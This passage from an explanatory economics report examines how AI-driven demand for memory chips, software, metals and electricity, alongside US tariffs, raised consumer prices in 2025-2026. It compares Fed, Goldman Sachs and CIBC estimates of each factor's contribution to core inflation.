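A bigger limitation of producer price indexes is that they cover only the output of US producers, while many of the laptops and phones Americans buy come from abroad, often with Korean memory inside. When a Chinese factory buys chips from Samsung, no US producer price index records the price. Soto and colleagues suggest using the Bank of Korea's export price indexes for DRAM and semiconductors as a proxy for memory costs. The Korean export price is close to the US import price, before shipping and tariffs, for memory that an American company imports directly. If the memory arrives inside a finished laptop, its higher cost becomes part of the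 laptop's import price, mixed with everything else that affects that price.

### From the chip to the price tag

The effect on the cost of a device depends on memory's share of that cost:

rise in cost = memory's share of cost × rise in the price of memory.

If memory makes up 10 percent of a laptop's cost and the price of memory triples, a rise of 200 percent, the laptop's cost would rise by 0.10 × 200 = 20 percent. With JPMorgan's upper figure of a 400 percent rise in memory prices, it would rise by 40 percent.

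The shopper's price depends on pass-through, the share of the extra cost that the manufacturer adds to the price. Suppose a laptop costs $800 to make, including $80 for memory, and sells for $1,000. If the memory rises to $240, the laptop costs $160 more to make.

| What the manufacturer does (illustrative) | New price | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the extra cost | $1,000 | 0% |
| Adds half of it | $1,080 | 8% |
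| Adds all of it | $1,160 | 16% |
| Keeps its markup at 25 percent of cost | $1,200 | 20% |

In the last case, the company's profit on each laptop rises from $200 to $240. That increase is only in proportion to its costs, but shoppers pay $40 more than they would if the price rose only by the added cost of memory.

The same shortage should raise the price of cheap devices by a larger percentage. If two phones each contain $20 of memory and the price of memory triples, each phone costs $40 more to make. That is 27 percent of the price of a $150 phone and 4 percent of the price of a $1,000 phone. Expensive phones usually have more memory, which narrows the gap but may not close it. Manufacturers can also keep the old price and install less memory, so the customer gets a device that is slower or stores less.

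Apple's price rises in June 2026 are the best-known example of a company passing higher component costs on to consumers. Rugaber puts the rises at about 15 to 25 percent for laptops and iPads, and Hoenig at 17 to 25 percent. The price of one top-end MacBook rose just under 18 percent, from $1,699 to $1,999. Apple blamed AI data centers' demand for memory and storage, and said, "We have never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly."

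Microsoft said that day that it would add $100 to the price of its Xbox console by 1 August, also because of memory costs. Sony raised the price of the PlayStation, and Dell and HP raised the prices of their laptops. Companies have a reason to blame suppliers for price rises, so these statements alone would be weak evidence. They are more convincing alongside the producer price data and because rival companies raised prices within a short time of each other. But they don't show how much of each increase went to pay for memory. Apple's figures are consistent with full pass-through of a moderate rise in costs or partial pass-through of a much larger one.

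### Retail prices up to October 2026

Company announcements cover list prices of selected models, while the CPI covers a broader range of devices and the prices shops charge after discounts. Its index for computers, which also includes accessories such as printers and smart home assistants, fell 4 percent between September and December 2025, then rose 4.6 percent by March 2026, according to FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026). The index is not seasonally adjusted, so holiday discounts probably exaggerate both movements. Over the six months, computer prices rose by less than half a percent.

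The larger increase came after Apple's announcement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for October gives the monthly changes below, and the last column shows the compounded change. The bureau couldn't publish 12-month changes for most categories, because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025.

| Percent change in the CPI | August | September | October | Three months |
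|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, accessories and smart home assistants | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Televisions | 1.4 | −1.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Smartphones | −1.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Software and accessories | −2.2 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −3.3 |
| Internet services | −0.7 | −1.3 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| All core goods | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Computer prices rose almost ten times as fast as those of core goods as a whole. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) puts the increase over the same three months at a yearly rate of 25 percent and reports that analysts at TD Securities and Morgan Stanley pointed to AI demand for chips. That rate is somewhat misleading about the autumn, though, because about two-thirds of the rise came in August. In September and October, prices rose at a yearly rate of about 12 percent.

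The August jump fits the timing of the price rises in June and July. The bureau collects most goods prices every month in the three largest areas but every other month elsewhere, so a price change at the end of June can take until August to show up fully in the index. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI said in July that the spillover from AI costs into consumer prices was still early.

The evidence for phones is much weaker. October's increase in smartphone prices was the largest on record, but it only made up for the fall in August. The sample of phones is also small, and the typical standard error for a monthly change in smartphone prices is 0.77 percentage points, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). October's 1.4 percent increase is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, so it could be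 a sampling accident. August's 3.8 percent rise in computer prices, which has a standard error of 0.64 points, is very unlikely to be one. EconoTimes also notes that Apple launched a new model, the iPhone Duo, in October, which makes the phone figure harder to interpret.

Phone prices may still matter more to shoppers than one would expect from these numbers. Eric Johnson of Columbia Business School called phones "the new milk" in CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices* (2026), meaning that people use phone prices to judge the cost of living.

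### Software with AI features

Software companies have been adding AI features to existing paid products, often subscriptions, and charging more for them. These features cost money to run because every request uses time on a server, whereas a traditional word processor costs its maker almost nothing each time someone uses it. Software companies that rent a model from an AI company typically pay by the token, a small piece of text. According to Soto and colleagues, that price includes computing and memory costs plus the AI company's markup. More expensive memory can therefore raise software prices too.

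However, the cost of a given amount of computing on leading AI processors has fallen steeply in recent years, according to Soto and colleagues. Whether an AI feature becomes cheaper or more expensive to provide depends on whether this decline outweighs the upward pressure on costs, and on how heavily customers use the feature. A price rise for software may also have little to do with costs, if companies have found that customers will pay more for AI.

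Measured software prices rose sharply in the first half of 2026. O'Trakoun reports that producer prices for application software were up 8.5 percent in the year to May, the largest increase since the series began in 1998. Consumer prices for software and accessories, as measured by the PCE index, were up 14.5 percent, the largest increase since at least 1977. This category added more than 0.15 percentage points to total PCE inflation that month. Hoenig reports that the corresponding CPI category was up 17 percent in June.

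Some of the surge in software prices may not be a true price rise, because the PCE index did not then adjust software for quality and could have counted a new AI feature as a price increase. The surge has also stopped for now, at least in the CPI, where software prices fell in two of the three months to October. That would fit one-time price increases better than a steady climb, although the category is small and its monthly changes are erratic.

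### Metals and building materials

A data center needs steel for its frame, copper for its wiring and aluminum for its cooling equipment, and the same metals go into cars, refrigerators and tools. In July some Fed participants said that steel for data centers had become much more expensive, and the Minneapolis Fed cites AI investment as a reason for higher construction costs.

The effect of data centers on consumer prices is harder to find for metals than for memory, partly because metal prices have not risen fivefold. In another invented example, if metal makes up 10 percent of the cost of making a washing machine and metal prices rise 15 percent, the machine costs 1.5 percent more to make. Data centers are also only one of many users of steel and copper, while they buy a large part of the world's advanced memory.

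The CPI data are mixed. Prices of major appliances rose 1.4 percent in August, were flat in September and rose another 1.4 percent in October. But new vehicles, which contain far more metal and have a much larger weight in the index, cost only 0.7 percent more in October than a year earlier. Carmakers may have absorbed some of their higher costs. Tariffs on imported metals and appliances also affect these prices, so an increase in appliance prices is poor evidence of an AI effect.

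### Electricity

Data centers raise electricity prices in two ways. They add to demand for power, which makes it more expensive when supply is tight. They also lead utilities to build power plants, lines and substations, and utilities generally recover the cost through the rates their customers pay. Those customers can include households with no connection to the data center.

The equipment itself has become more expensive. O'Trakoun found that prices for switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, were rising at double-digit rates, close to those during the pandemic shortages. Engineering services for power and other utility projects cost 7.3 percent more in May than a year earlier, the largest rise since the series began in 2009. Turbines are also scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Fed staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that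 waiting times for some gas turbines have grown from two years to more than five, according to JRJ's Chinese-language summary, *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026) ("Fed paper reveals the reality gap behind the AI boom").

Household electricity prices rose 5.9 percent in the year to May 2026, Rugaber reports, compared with about 2 percent a year in early 2025. In February, Goldman Sachs had forecast rises of 6 percent in both 2026 and 2027. The increase has since slowed to only about 0.6 percent in total between April and October, after seasonal adjustment, according to monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of that rise came in October.

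Electricity has almost eight times the weight of computers in the CPI, so even a moderate rise in its price matters to households and to total inflation. But household electricity counts as energy, which core inflation excludes, so higher power bills don't directly raise core goods prices.

Electricity prices affect core prices only through businesses' costs, so the participants' remark in September about AI and core goods can't refer to people's power bills. Factories, shops and hotels may pass on their higher power bills, but for most businesses the effect is small. If a company spends 3 percent of its budget on electricity, a 6 percent rise in the price of power raises its total costs by 0.18 percent. Much of that increase would also show up in the prices of services, such as hotel stays and restaurant meals, rather than goods.

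### What the Fed's economists found

The paper by Carollo and colleagues is the most direct account by Fed economists of which prices the buildout has raised. The Fed published it on 12 November 2026, but they completed most of the analysis in June. It is a discussion paper and represents their views, not the Board's.

They found that prices had climbed for direct inputs to data centers. JRJ's summary lists memory chips, data storage devices, and bare and assembled circuit boards. Circuit boards go into nearly all electronics, so manufacturers face price pressure on more than memory.

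Carollo and colleagues examine consumer prices in a PCE category that combines video, audio, photographic and computer equipment with software and recorded media. Prices in this category rose nearly 8 percent in the 12 months to March 2026, after falling by an average of about 3 percent a year over the previous three years, a swing of about 11 percentage points. They say software was an important reason for the rise, which may partly reflect the addition of AI features. Storage devices also contributed.

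Those data end before Apple, Microsoft and others raised prices. Prices of video and information processing equipment rose 12.2 percent through July, according to similar figures from the Minneapolis Fed reported in The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). They had fallen 6.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. Consumer technology prices therefore seem to have risen faster after the period that Carollo and colleagues studied, as one would expect if memory costs take months to affect retail prices.

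The paper found that the effects were large enough to raise total inflation, but they remained modest in the overall PCE index, according to JRJ's summary. Any savings from AI, such as lower prices from companies that use it to cut production costs, were not yet visible. The increases were also concentrated in certain categories. Related research cited in the summary found that since January 2025, inflation had been about 5 percentage points higher in the core PCE categories most exposed to data centers than in those with middling exposure.

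This comparison is stronger evidence than a list of products that became more expensive, because some prices are always rising fast. Strong demand throughout the economy would not by itself explain why the increases cluster in products that share inputs with data centers. But the most exposed categories include electronics, many of which the United States imports, so tariffs could account for part of the 5-point gap.

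## Why would the effect of tariffs on inflation fade?

Tariffs add to inflation only while they are pushing prices up, so their effect fades even if prices stay high. US tariff rates also fell in early 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down many of the previous year's increases. The effect had therefore very likely begun to fade by September 2026. How far it had faded is less clear, because sellers pass tariffs on slowly and the government kept introducing new ones.

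### The base effect

Suppose a tariff raises the price of a toy from $100 to $105 within a year. That adds 5 percentage points to the toy's inflation rate that year. If the price then stays at $105, the tariff adds nothing to inflation the next year, although parents still pay $5 more. Economists call this a base effect because the earlier price in the comparison, the base, now includes the increase.

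Prices often rise in steps, and when they do, the effect on inflation also fades in steps. In this invented example, the toy's price rises by $1 a month from May to September 2025 and then stays flat.

| Month | Price | Change over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $100 | 0% |
| July 2025 | $103 | 3.0% |
| September 2025 | $105 | 5.0% |
| April 2026 | $105 | 5.0% |
| July 2026 | $105 | 1.9% |
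| September 2026 | $105 | 0% |

Inflation starts to slow in May 2026, a year after the first step, and the price never falls. Fed staff had forecast a similar pattern in the Federal Reserve's October 2025 minutes. They expected tariffs to push up inflation in 2025 and 2026 before it resumed its earlier decline.

A new tariff can start the process again, but one that replaces an old tariff at the same rate shouldn't, because the seller's costs stay the same.

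### Tariff rates in 2025 and 2026

*Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time* (Minton, Ray and Somale, 2026) lists 26 tariff changes between February and November 2025. President Trump began with two tariffs of 10 percent each on all Chinese goods. In April he added "reciprocal" tariffs of 10 percent on most goods from nearly every other country and far higher ones on China, though he withdrew most of the Chinese increase in May. He raised reciprocal rates for many countries again in August and cut the tariffs on China by 10 percentage points in November.

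In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law didn't authorize the reciprocal tariffs and several others imposed under it. Tariffs imposed under other laws, such as those on steel and cars, stayed in place. A temporary 10 percent tariff took effect on 24 February and covered about 34 percent of imports, the Tax Foundation estimates. According to the law firm Wiley's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026), the government replaced it when it expired on 24 July with tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 trading partners it accused of failings over forced labor. In late November the US trade office announced more tariffs, on 14 economies it accused of industrial overcapacity.

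The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the average effective tariff rate, which is the average across all imports, including those that pay nothing. 정 (2026), in *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망* ("Trump's new tariffs would recover 80% of lost US revenue"), reports these figures from the lab:

| Date | Average effective tariff rate |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.5% |
| April 2025, after the reciprocal tariffs | Almost 23% |
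| February 2026, just before the ruling | 13.8% |
| November 2026 | 11.2% |
| If the November tariffs take effect | 13.9% |

Other estimates of the average tariff rate are lower. *TPC Tariff Tracker* (McClelland and Wong, 2026) puts it at 9.6 percent in September 2026, and *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV* (Krugman, 2026) puts it at about 7 percent in November, after allowing for workarounds and exemptions. Estimates based on tariffs collected tend to be lower than those based on legal rates, partly because buyers switch away from the most heavily taxed goods.

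The government also has to repay what it collected under the overturned tariffs. McClelland and Wong cite an official estimate of $166 billion. ABC News (2026) reported that the government had paid out roughly $20 billion by early June. By November, refunds had reached nearly half of the tariff revenue for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026) ("After the overcapacity tariffs, what is the overall US tariff rate?"). The refunds go to the importers that paid the tariffs, and they don't have to lower their prices.

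### Why shoppers pay months later

Tariffs take time to affect shop prices, partly because goods from China take about a month to arrive by sea, and new tariffs generally don't apply to goods already on the way. Shops then sell the stock they bought before the tariff.

Companies may also delay price increases, either by choice or because they have to. In the New York Fed's *More Tariff Pass‑Through Is in the Pipeline* (2026), some businesses said that fixed-price contracts kept them from charging more until the contracts ran out. Others raised prices gradually to avoid shocking their customers. Mau (2026) points out in *Mitigating tariffs via USMCA may have limited 2025 price increases* that part of the cost may never reach shoppers, because foreign exporters can cut their prices and importers or retailers can accept lower profit margins.

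Tariffs take longest to affect the prices of US-made goods. American manufacturers pay more for imported parts, and they can charge more when competing imports become more expensive. *Are Tariffs Raising U.S. Retail Prices?* (Cavallo, 2025) tracked more than 350,000 products at major retailers and found that prices rose gradually for both imports and US-made goods.

*How Fast Do Tariffs Pass Through into Consumer Prices?* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the timing, which Brown (2026) summarizes in *Tariffs can keep pushing up goods prices for a year*. Nearly 90 percent of a tariff shows up in import prices almost immediately. About half of the direct effect on retail prices appears within three months and nearly all of it within six. The effect on prices of US-made goods more than doubles between the sixth and twelfth months, and eventually makes up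 about a third of the total.

The three economists' rule of thumb is that each percentage point added to the average tariff raises consumer goods prices by about a quarter of a percent after a year. The average tariff rose from 2.6 to 13 percent during 2025, according to *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026). By this rule, goods prices would rise by about 2.6 percent, which is close to the 2.9 percentage points that the three economists estimate tariffs had added to goods inflation by February 2026.

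### How complete was pass-through by early 2026?

Minton and colleagues, who work at the Fed's Board, reached a similar figure by another route. For each of 59 categories of core goods, they calculated how much the tariffs would raise the price if sellers added exactly the extra cost:

predicted price rise = imports' share of the retail price × rise in the tariff rate.

They then checked whether prices rose faster in categories with larger predicted effects, and how many months after each tariff the increases came. About half of the predicted rise had appeared after three months and all of it after seven. They estimate that by February 2026 tariffs had raised core goods prices by 3.1 percent and that pass-through was "effectively complete".

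Even with complete pass-through in this sense, the shop price rises by a much smaller percentage than the tariff. On average, tariffed goods sell for 2.7 times their price at the border. If a lamp costs $10 to import and $27 in the shop, a 10 percent tariff adds $1, which raises the shop price by 3.7 percent.

Comparing categories misses any effect that tariffs have on all goods at once. For example, shoppers who pay more for tariffed products may have less to spend on everything else, which would hold other prices down. When Minton and colleagues stopped controlling for movements common to all goods, the estimated effect fell by about half. They consider this lower figure tentative because something else could have held goods prices down at the same time.

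If the higher of the two estimates is right, tariffs explain all of the unusual rise in core goods prices up to February, and core goods inflation should soon have returned to its pre-pandemic rate of about −0.7 percent a year. But it was 2.3 percent in both February and July, according to *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* (Mehrotra and Waugh, 2026). Either tariffs explained less of the rise than the higher estimate implies, or something else, such as the AI buildout or a further round of tariff increases, kept inflation up as their effect faded.

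### Had the effect waned by September?

Most estimates suggest that the effect had faded. According to Brown's account of the New York research, the effect on consumer goods inflation peaked near 3 percentage points in February and eased to about 2 by August. This comparison is the most useful because both figures come from the same method. Brown links the decline to the Supreme Court ruling, but the ruling probably doesn't explain all of it. By the same economists' rule of thumb, a drop in the average tariff from 13.8 to 11.2 percent would lower goods prices by only about 0.65 percent after a year. The base effect could account for much of the rest.

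Mau and Smith's study for the Dallas Fed, *Effects of realized tariff changes on PCE prices peaked in first quarter*, also dates the peak to February. They used the tariffs importers actually paid, which averaged 2.3 percent of the value of imports in 2024, reached 10.9 percent in October 2025 and fell to 9.4 percent by December. Costs at the border had therefore started to ease before the ruling. The St. Louis Fed's *Tariff Effects on Inflation Stabilize in Recent Months* (2026) also found that the upward pressure moderated in the first half of 2026.

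Price increases had also become less widespread. Early in 2026, prices in more than 80 percent of core goods categories had risen over the previous three months. By July the share was 53.6 percent, almost exactly the average for 2018 and 2019, according to TD Economics. This measure doesn't reflect how fast prices are rising, so it could miss a few large increases. But the decline is what one would expect if most companies had finished passing on the 2025 tariffs.

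Clothing, which is heavily tariffed and has no obvious connection with AI, shows the opposite pattern. Mehrotra and Waugh report that 12-month inflation in clothing and footwear was near zero before the pandemic and still only 0.3 percent in December 2025, but rose to 3.5 percent by July 2026. For the 12-month rate to rise that much, clothing prices must have gone up about 3 percentage points more in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Much of the tariff effect on clothing therefore seems to have arrived just as the overall effect was supposed to be fading.

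Mehrotra and Waugh found the same delay across core goods other than video and computer equipment. Through December 2025, inflation was no more unusual in heavily tariffed categories than in others, but by July 2026 tariffs and unusual inflation were clearly related. That is hard to reconcile with Minton and colleagues' finding that pass-through was nearly complete by February. The studies use different baselines. Mehrotra and Waugh compare inflation in each category with its 2015 to 2019 average, while Minton and colleagues use data starting in 2024.

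The effect of tariffs on inflation should fade later for furniture because its 25 percent tariff took effect only in October 2025. If pass-through takes seven months, stores were raising prices until about May 2026, and all of those increases were still part of the 12-month inflation rate in September. They would drop out between autumn 2026 and spring 2027. The new tariff replaced the reciprocal tariff on the same goods, so it added less than 25 percent to costs for many suppliers. The effect should fade earlier for toys, which come mostly from China, since Chinese goods faced tariff increases from February 2025 and a cut that November.

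The evidence supports the claim that tariffs' total effect on inflation "waned", though there are clear exceptions. Mehrotra and Waugh estimate that tariffs were still adding 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to core inflation in July.

### The case that more was on the way

In May 2026 the New York Fed asked businesses in its region that had paid tariffs directly whether they had finished raising prices. Forty-seven percent of service firms and 44 percent of manufacturers said they had more tariff-related increases to come, and some planned increases more than six months away. Pass-through was therefore probably incomplete, but the survey doesn't show that the remaining effect was large, because it counts companies regardless of the size of their increases.

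Prices of US-made goods also respond slowly to tariffs. If they keep adjusting for up to a year, the reciprocal tariff increases of August 2025 could still have been pushing them up in August 2026. New car prices had barely risen despite heavy tariffs, and Mehrotra and Waugh list new cars among the possible sources of further price increases. Brown reports that Amiti and colleagues expect tariff pressure to pick up again as tariffs on Canadian goods filter through and higher car tariffs take effect in 2027.

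In August, *Behind Stable July CPI* (Cloud Y, 2026) described one set of tariff effects on core goods as fading while another was beginning. This is compatible with what participants said in September, because the total effect of tariffs can shrink while some prices are still rising. In the Federal Reserve's July minutes, several participants expected the newly announced tariffs to have only a modest effect on inflation.

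It was reasonable to expect the effect to fade because the July tariffs mostly replaced an expiring tariff and many products were exempt. Excluding China and Brazil, 65 percent of imports from the affected countries were charged nothing under the new tariffs and only 17 percent were charged the full rate, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

The November tariffs would raise the effective tariff rate from 11.2 to 13.9 percent, which would raise consumer goods prices by about 0.7 percent after a year, by the rule of thumb from New York. Caixin reports that Goldman Sachs expects the effective rate to rise by only 1.4 percentage points, which would roughly halve the effect on prices. Either increase could make the tariff effect on inflation grow again in 2027.

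### Tariffs on chips and electronics

A broad tariff on semiconductors would make it very hard to separate the effects of tariffs from those of AI, because both would raise the cost of the chips in a laptop. The main rounds of tariffs have avoided this. The reciprocal tariffs exempted electronics, and the November plan exempts semiconductors, according to 中财网's *特朗普新关税将整体税率推回13.9% 实际冲击小于预期* (2026) ("Trump's new tariffs push the overall rate back to 13.9%, with less impact than expected"). Krugman adds that AI companies in particular have won exemptions for chips from Asia.

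Finished electronics are less shielded from tariffs. The first two tariffs on China in 2025 covered all goods, including computers. Minton and colleagues calculated that the year's tariffs could raise the price of some computer equipment by about 8 percent, among the largest effects for any category. Tariffs may therefore have caused some of the increase in computer prices up to early 2026.

The Supreme Court ended those two tariffs in February 2026, and Mehrotra and Waugh describe video and computer equipment as largely free of tariffs, so tariffs are a poor explanation for the jump in computer prices that summer. Tariffs may become harder to rule out later, because 中财网 lists electronics, along with clothing and appliances, among the products that the November tariffs would affect most. A tariff could then make a laptop more expensive even if the chips inside it were exempt.

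## How much has AI added to inflation, compared with tariffs?

Estimates published between July and November 2026 put AI's contribution to US inflation at 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points. Tariffs were probably adding about as much, between 0.2 and 0.5 points. In July, core inflation was 1.3 points above the Fed's target, so the two together leave a substantial part of the excess unexplained.

### The swing in computer prices

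The most direct comparison comes from the Minneapolis Fed study of 28 August 2026, in which Mehrotra and Waugh estimated both effects from the same price data. For AI, they used a single PCE category, video and information processing equipment, which they describe as largely free of tariffs. The estimate assumes that without AI, prices in this category would have kept falling by 6.5 percent a year, as they did from 2015 to 2019. AI then accounts for the whole swing to July's 12.2 percent rise, or 12.2 + 6.5 = 18.7 percentage points. The category makes up 2.4 percent of the core PCE index, so the effect on core inflation is

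0.024 × 18.7 = 0.45 percentage points.

The study estimates that AI has added about 0.4 points to inflation. Roughly 0.29 points come from price increases and the other 0.16 from price cuts that didn't happen. The missing cuts raise inflation because falling electronics prices used to offset price increases elsewhere.

The category almost certainly includes software as well as hardware, although The News International attributes the result to AI hardware demand. The national accounts class consumer software as information processing equipment. Consumer software made up 1.2 percent of the core PCE index in March, which would be half of the category's weight. Hardware alone therefore probably added much less than 0.45 points.

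To estimate the tariff effect, Mehrotra and Waugh predicted how much prices in each of the other core goods categories would rise under full pass-through, as Minton and colleagues had done. They then compared each prediction with the category's excess inflation, which is its inflation rate minus its 2015 to 2019 average. MPR News' *More tariffs costs are being passed on to consumers* (2026) gives two examples. Women's and girls' clothing had a predicted tariff effect of 4.77 percent and excess inflation of 4.66 percent. Household supplies had a predicted effect of 1.63 percent but almost no excess inflation.

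The two economists then fitted a line through all the categories to find how much excess inflation typically rose with the predicted tariff effect. They applied that relationship to each category, weighted the results by share of spending, and added them up. The estimated contribution of tariffs to core inflation was 0.23 percentage points when every category counted equally in fitting the line, and 0.38 when larger categories counted more.

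The AI estimate counts all the unusual inflation in one category as AI's effect, whatever caused it, whereas the tariff estimate counts only inflation that follows the pattern of tariff exposure. The 0.45 figure therefore tends to overstate AI's effect within the category, but it leaves out any effect AI had on other products through electricity or metal prices.

The tariff figure also rose as more data came in. In April, *Tariffs can’t explain rising goods inflation* (Mehrotra and Waugh, 2026) predicted that tariffs would be adding 0.5 points to core inflation. But the categories where prices had risen about as much as predicted, such as furniture, accounted for at most 0.2 points. Mehrotra told MPR News that the extra months of data showed "a clearer imprint from tariffs", and that AI's effect was "on the same order of magnitude".

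### Counting the effect channel by channel

Goldman Sachs instead estimated the effect of each route by which AI reaches prices and added them up. In July its economist Megan Peters put the total effect on core PCE inflation at about 0.2 percentage points and expected it to reach 0.5 by the end of the year, according to the Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs sees new inflation pressure from AI*. Most of the expected increase came from software and accessories, a category whose prices Goldman linked closely to those of memory chips. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Goldman expected software and accessories prices to be rising by about 30 percent a year in November. With a weight of about 1.2 percent, the category would add 0.012 × 30 = 0.36 points. Electricity was already adding about 0.08 points.

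By October, Goldman's estimate was 45 basis points. Two Chinese-language summaries, by Cnfol and JRJ, give this split:

| Channel | Effect on core PCE inflation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Software and accessories | 0.20 |
| Computers and other consumer electronics | 0.15 |
| Electricity, through businesses' costs | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Industrial metals used in data centers | 0.05 |
| Total | About 0.45 |

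The electronics figure covers the coming year, so it is partly a forecast. Goldman also thought that about half of the total came from how the government measures prices, mainly those of software and accessories. That would leave a little over 0.2 points of actual price increases.

The estimate more than doubled in three months, as Goldman had largely expected. In its July note, the bank predicted 50 basis points by the end of the year, and in October it predicted the same peak. Goldman also broadened its analysis in October, adding metals to the total and checking whether construction wages were rising faster in states with many data centers. It found no good evidence that they were.

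The makeup of Goldman's estimate changed more than its total. In July, Goldman expected software and accessories to provide most of the peak effect. By October, they made up less than half of the estimate, and computers and other electronics had become a large part of it. This may be partly because the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed its method for pricing consumer software between the two notes.

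Peters also found that the effect was largely confined to the US. In Canada, Australia, Europe, the UK and Japan, it averaged about 10 basis points at its peak, even though buyers there face the same memory shortage. The main difference is that software and accessories make up about 1 percent of the US index and less than half a percent of the others. In the UK, for example, a 20 percent rise in software prices would add less than 4 basis points to core inflation. Much of the US figure therefore depends on whether Americans really spend that much on software.

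### Adding the effect on total demand

Neither estimate includes the effect of AI investment on demand throughout the economy, which worried several Fed participants in July. Shenfeld and Lao (2026), economists at the Canadian bank CIBC, tried to include it in *Quantifying the AI hit to US inflation*. They began with the direct effect on computers, software, accessories and household electricity. In May, these products added about 0.3 percentage points more to total PCE inflation than they had on average from 1991 to 2019. Like the Minneapolis method, theirs attributes the whole difference to AI, and they call it "an admittedly rough guide".

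The demand effect works through the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without strain. CIBC counted both AI investment, minus imports, and extra spending by people whose AI shares had gone up. Together they had raised the output gap by about 1.3 percentage points in 2026. The bank assumed that each point adds 0.1 points to annual inflation:

1.3 × 0.1 = 0.13 percentage points.

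With the direct effect, that makes about 0.4 points for 2026, up from 0.1 in 2024.

A simulation with the Fed's main economic model suggests the demand effect was smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the data center buildout and the related rise in share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. By CIBC's rule, that would add only 0.06 percentage points to inflation. Data center spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 point of that was spent on imported equipment, which adds to demand for foreign factories rather than American ones. In the simulation, the Fed also raises interest rates in response, which reduces other spending, such as on housing. CIBC subtracted imports too, but it added up AI's contributions to growth without allowing for higher interest rates.

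Both figures depend heavily on the assumption that each percentage point added to the output gap raises inflation by 0.1 points. Economists disagree about how strongly inflation responds to an overheated economy. If the true increase were 0.3 points, CIBC's demand effect would be about 0.4 points, larger than the direct effect.

### The estimates side by side

On 10 November, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave the latest estimate from a Fed official. She said that AI-related price pressures explained about a quarter of above-target core inflation in the year to September, and that tariffs and energy each explained a similar share (Ehsan, 2026, *Fed’s Bowman Says AI Now Drives About a Quarter of America’s Excess*). The estimate is Bowman's own, not an official Fed statistic.

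Core inflation was 3.0 percent in August, according to JRJ, and 3.3 percent in October. If September's rate was between the two, the excess over 2 percent was 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, and a quarter of it was 0.25 to 0.33 points.

| Estimate | Period | Index | What counts as AI | Compared with | AI (points) | Tariffs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and Waugh, August | Year to July 2026 | Core PCE | Video and information processing equipment | 2015–19 price trend | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.38 |
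| Goldman Sachs, July | Mid-2026 | Core PCE | Memory, software, electricity | Sum of separate channels | 0.2 | None given |
| Goldman Sachs, October | Autumn 2026 | Core PCE | Software, electronics, electricity, metals | Sum of separate channels | 0.45 | Combined with energy |
| Shenfeld and Lao, direct effect | Year to May 2026 | Total PCE | Computers, software, electricity | 1991–2019 average contribution | 0.3 | None given |
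| Shenfeld and Lao, with demand | 2026 | Total PCE | The same, plus extra demand | The same, plus output gap without AI | 0.4 | None given |
| Bowman, November | Year to September 2026 | Core PCE | AI-related price pressures | 2 percent target | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |

These estimates all rely on the same government price data, and software and computers account for much of the AI effect in every estimate that lists its categories. Their agreement on roughly 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. If the PCE index overstates software inflation, most of them are too high.

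### Why the figures differ

The choice of comparison matters most. Nobody can observe what computers would have cost without the AI boom, so every estimate has to assume it. The Minneapolis result changes by about half depending on that assumption:

| Assumed yearly price change without AI | Swing (points) | AI's effect on core inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.2 | 0.29 |
| Down 3 percent | 15.2 | 0.36 |
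| Down 6.5 percent, as in 2015–19 | 18.7 | 0.45 |

The middle row is close to the recent trend. In a similar category, Carollo and colleagues found that prices had fallen by about 3 percent a year in the three years before the boom reached them. There is a good case for that baseline, because price declines had already slowed before memory became scarce. CIBC's long baseline has a steeper decline because it includes the 1990s, when computer prices fell far faster than they did in 2015 to 2019.

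Tariff estimates have the same problem. The St. Louis Fed's *How Tariffs Are Affecting Prices in 2025* measured price changes against their 2024 trend, which already differed from the trend before the pandemic. In a separate October note, according to JRJ, Goldman compared core inflation in August with the bank's forecast from the start of the year. Inflation was 0.7 points higher than forecast, and consumer electronics explained more than 0.3 points of the gap. Because that figure measures a departure from Goldman's forecast, it can't be added to the 45 basis points.

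Estimates for total and core inflation also differ. Only total inflation includes household electricity, through which Goldman thinks data centers add another 5 to 10 basis points. Computers and software add slightly less to total inflation than to core, because they have a smaller weight in an index that also includes food and energy.

The estimates also cover different periods, which matters because AI's effect was growing. CIBC's direct estimate ends in May, before Apple and Microsoft announced their price rises. The Minneapolis figures end in July, before the CPI for computers jumped 3.8 percent in August. A Minneapolis estimate for the autumn might well be higher, unless the new software method lowered it.

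### Products affected by both

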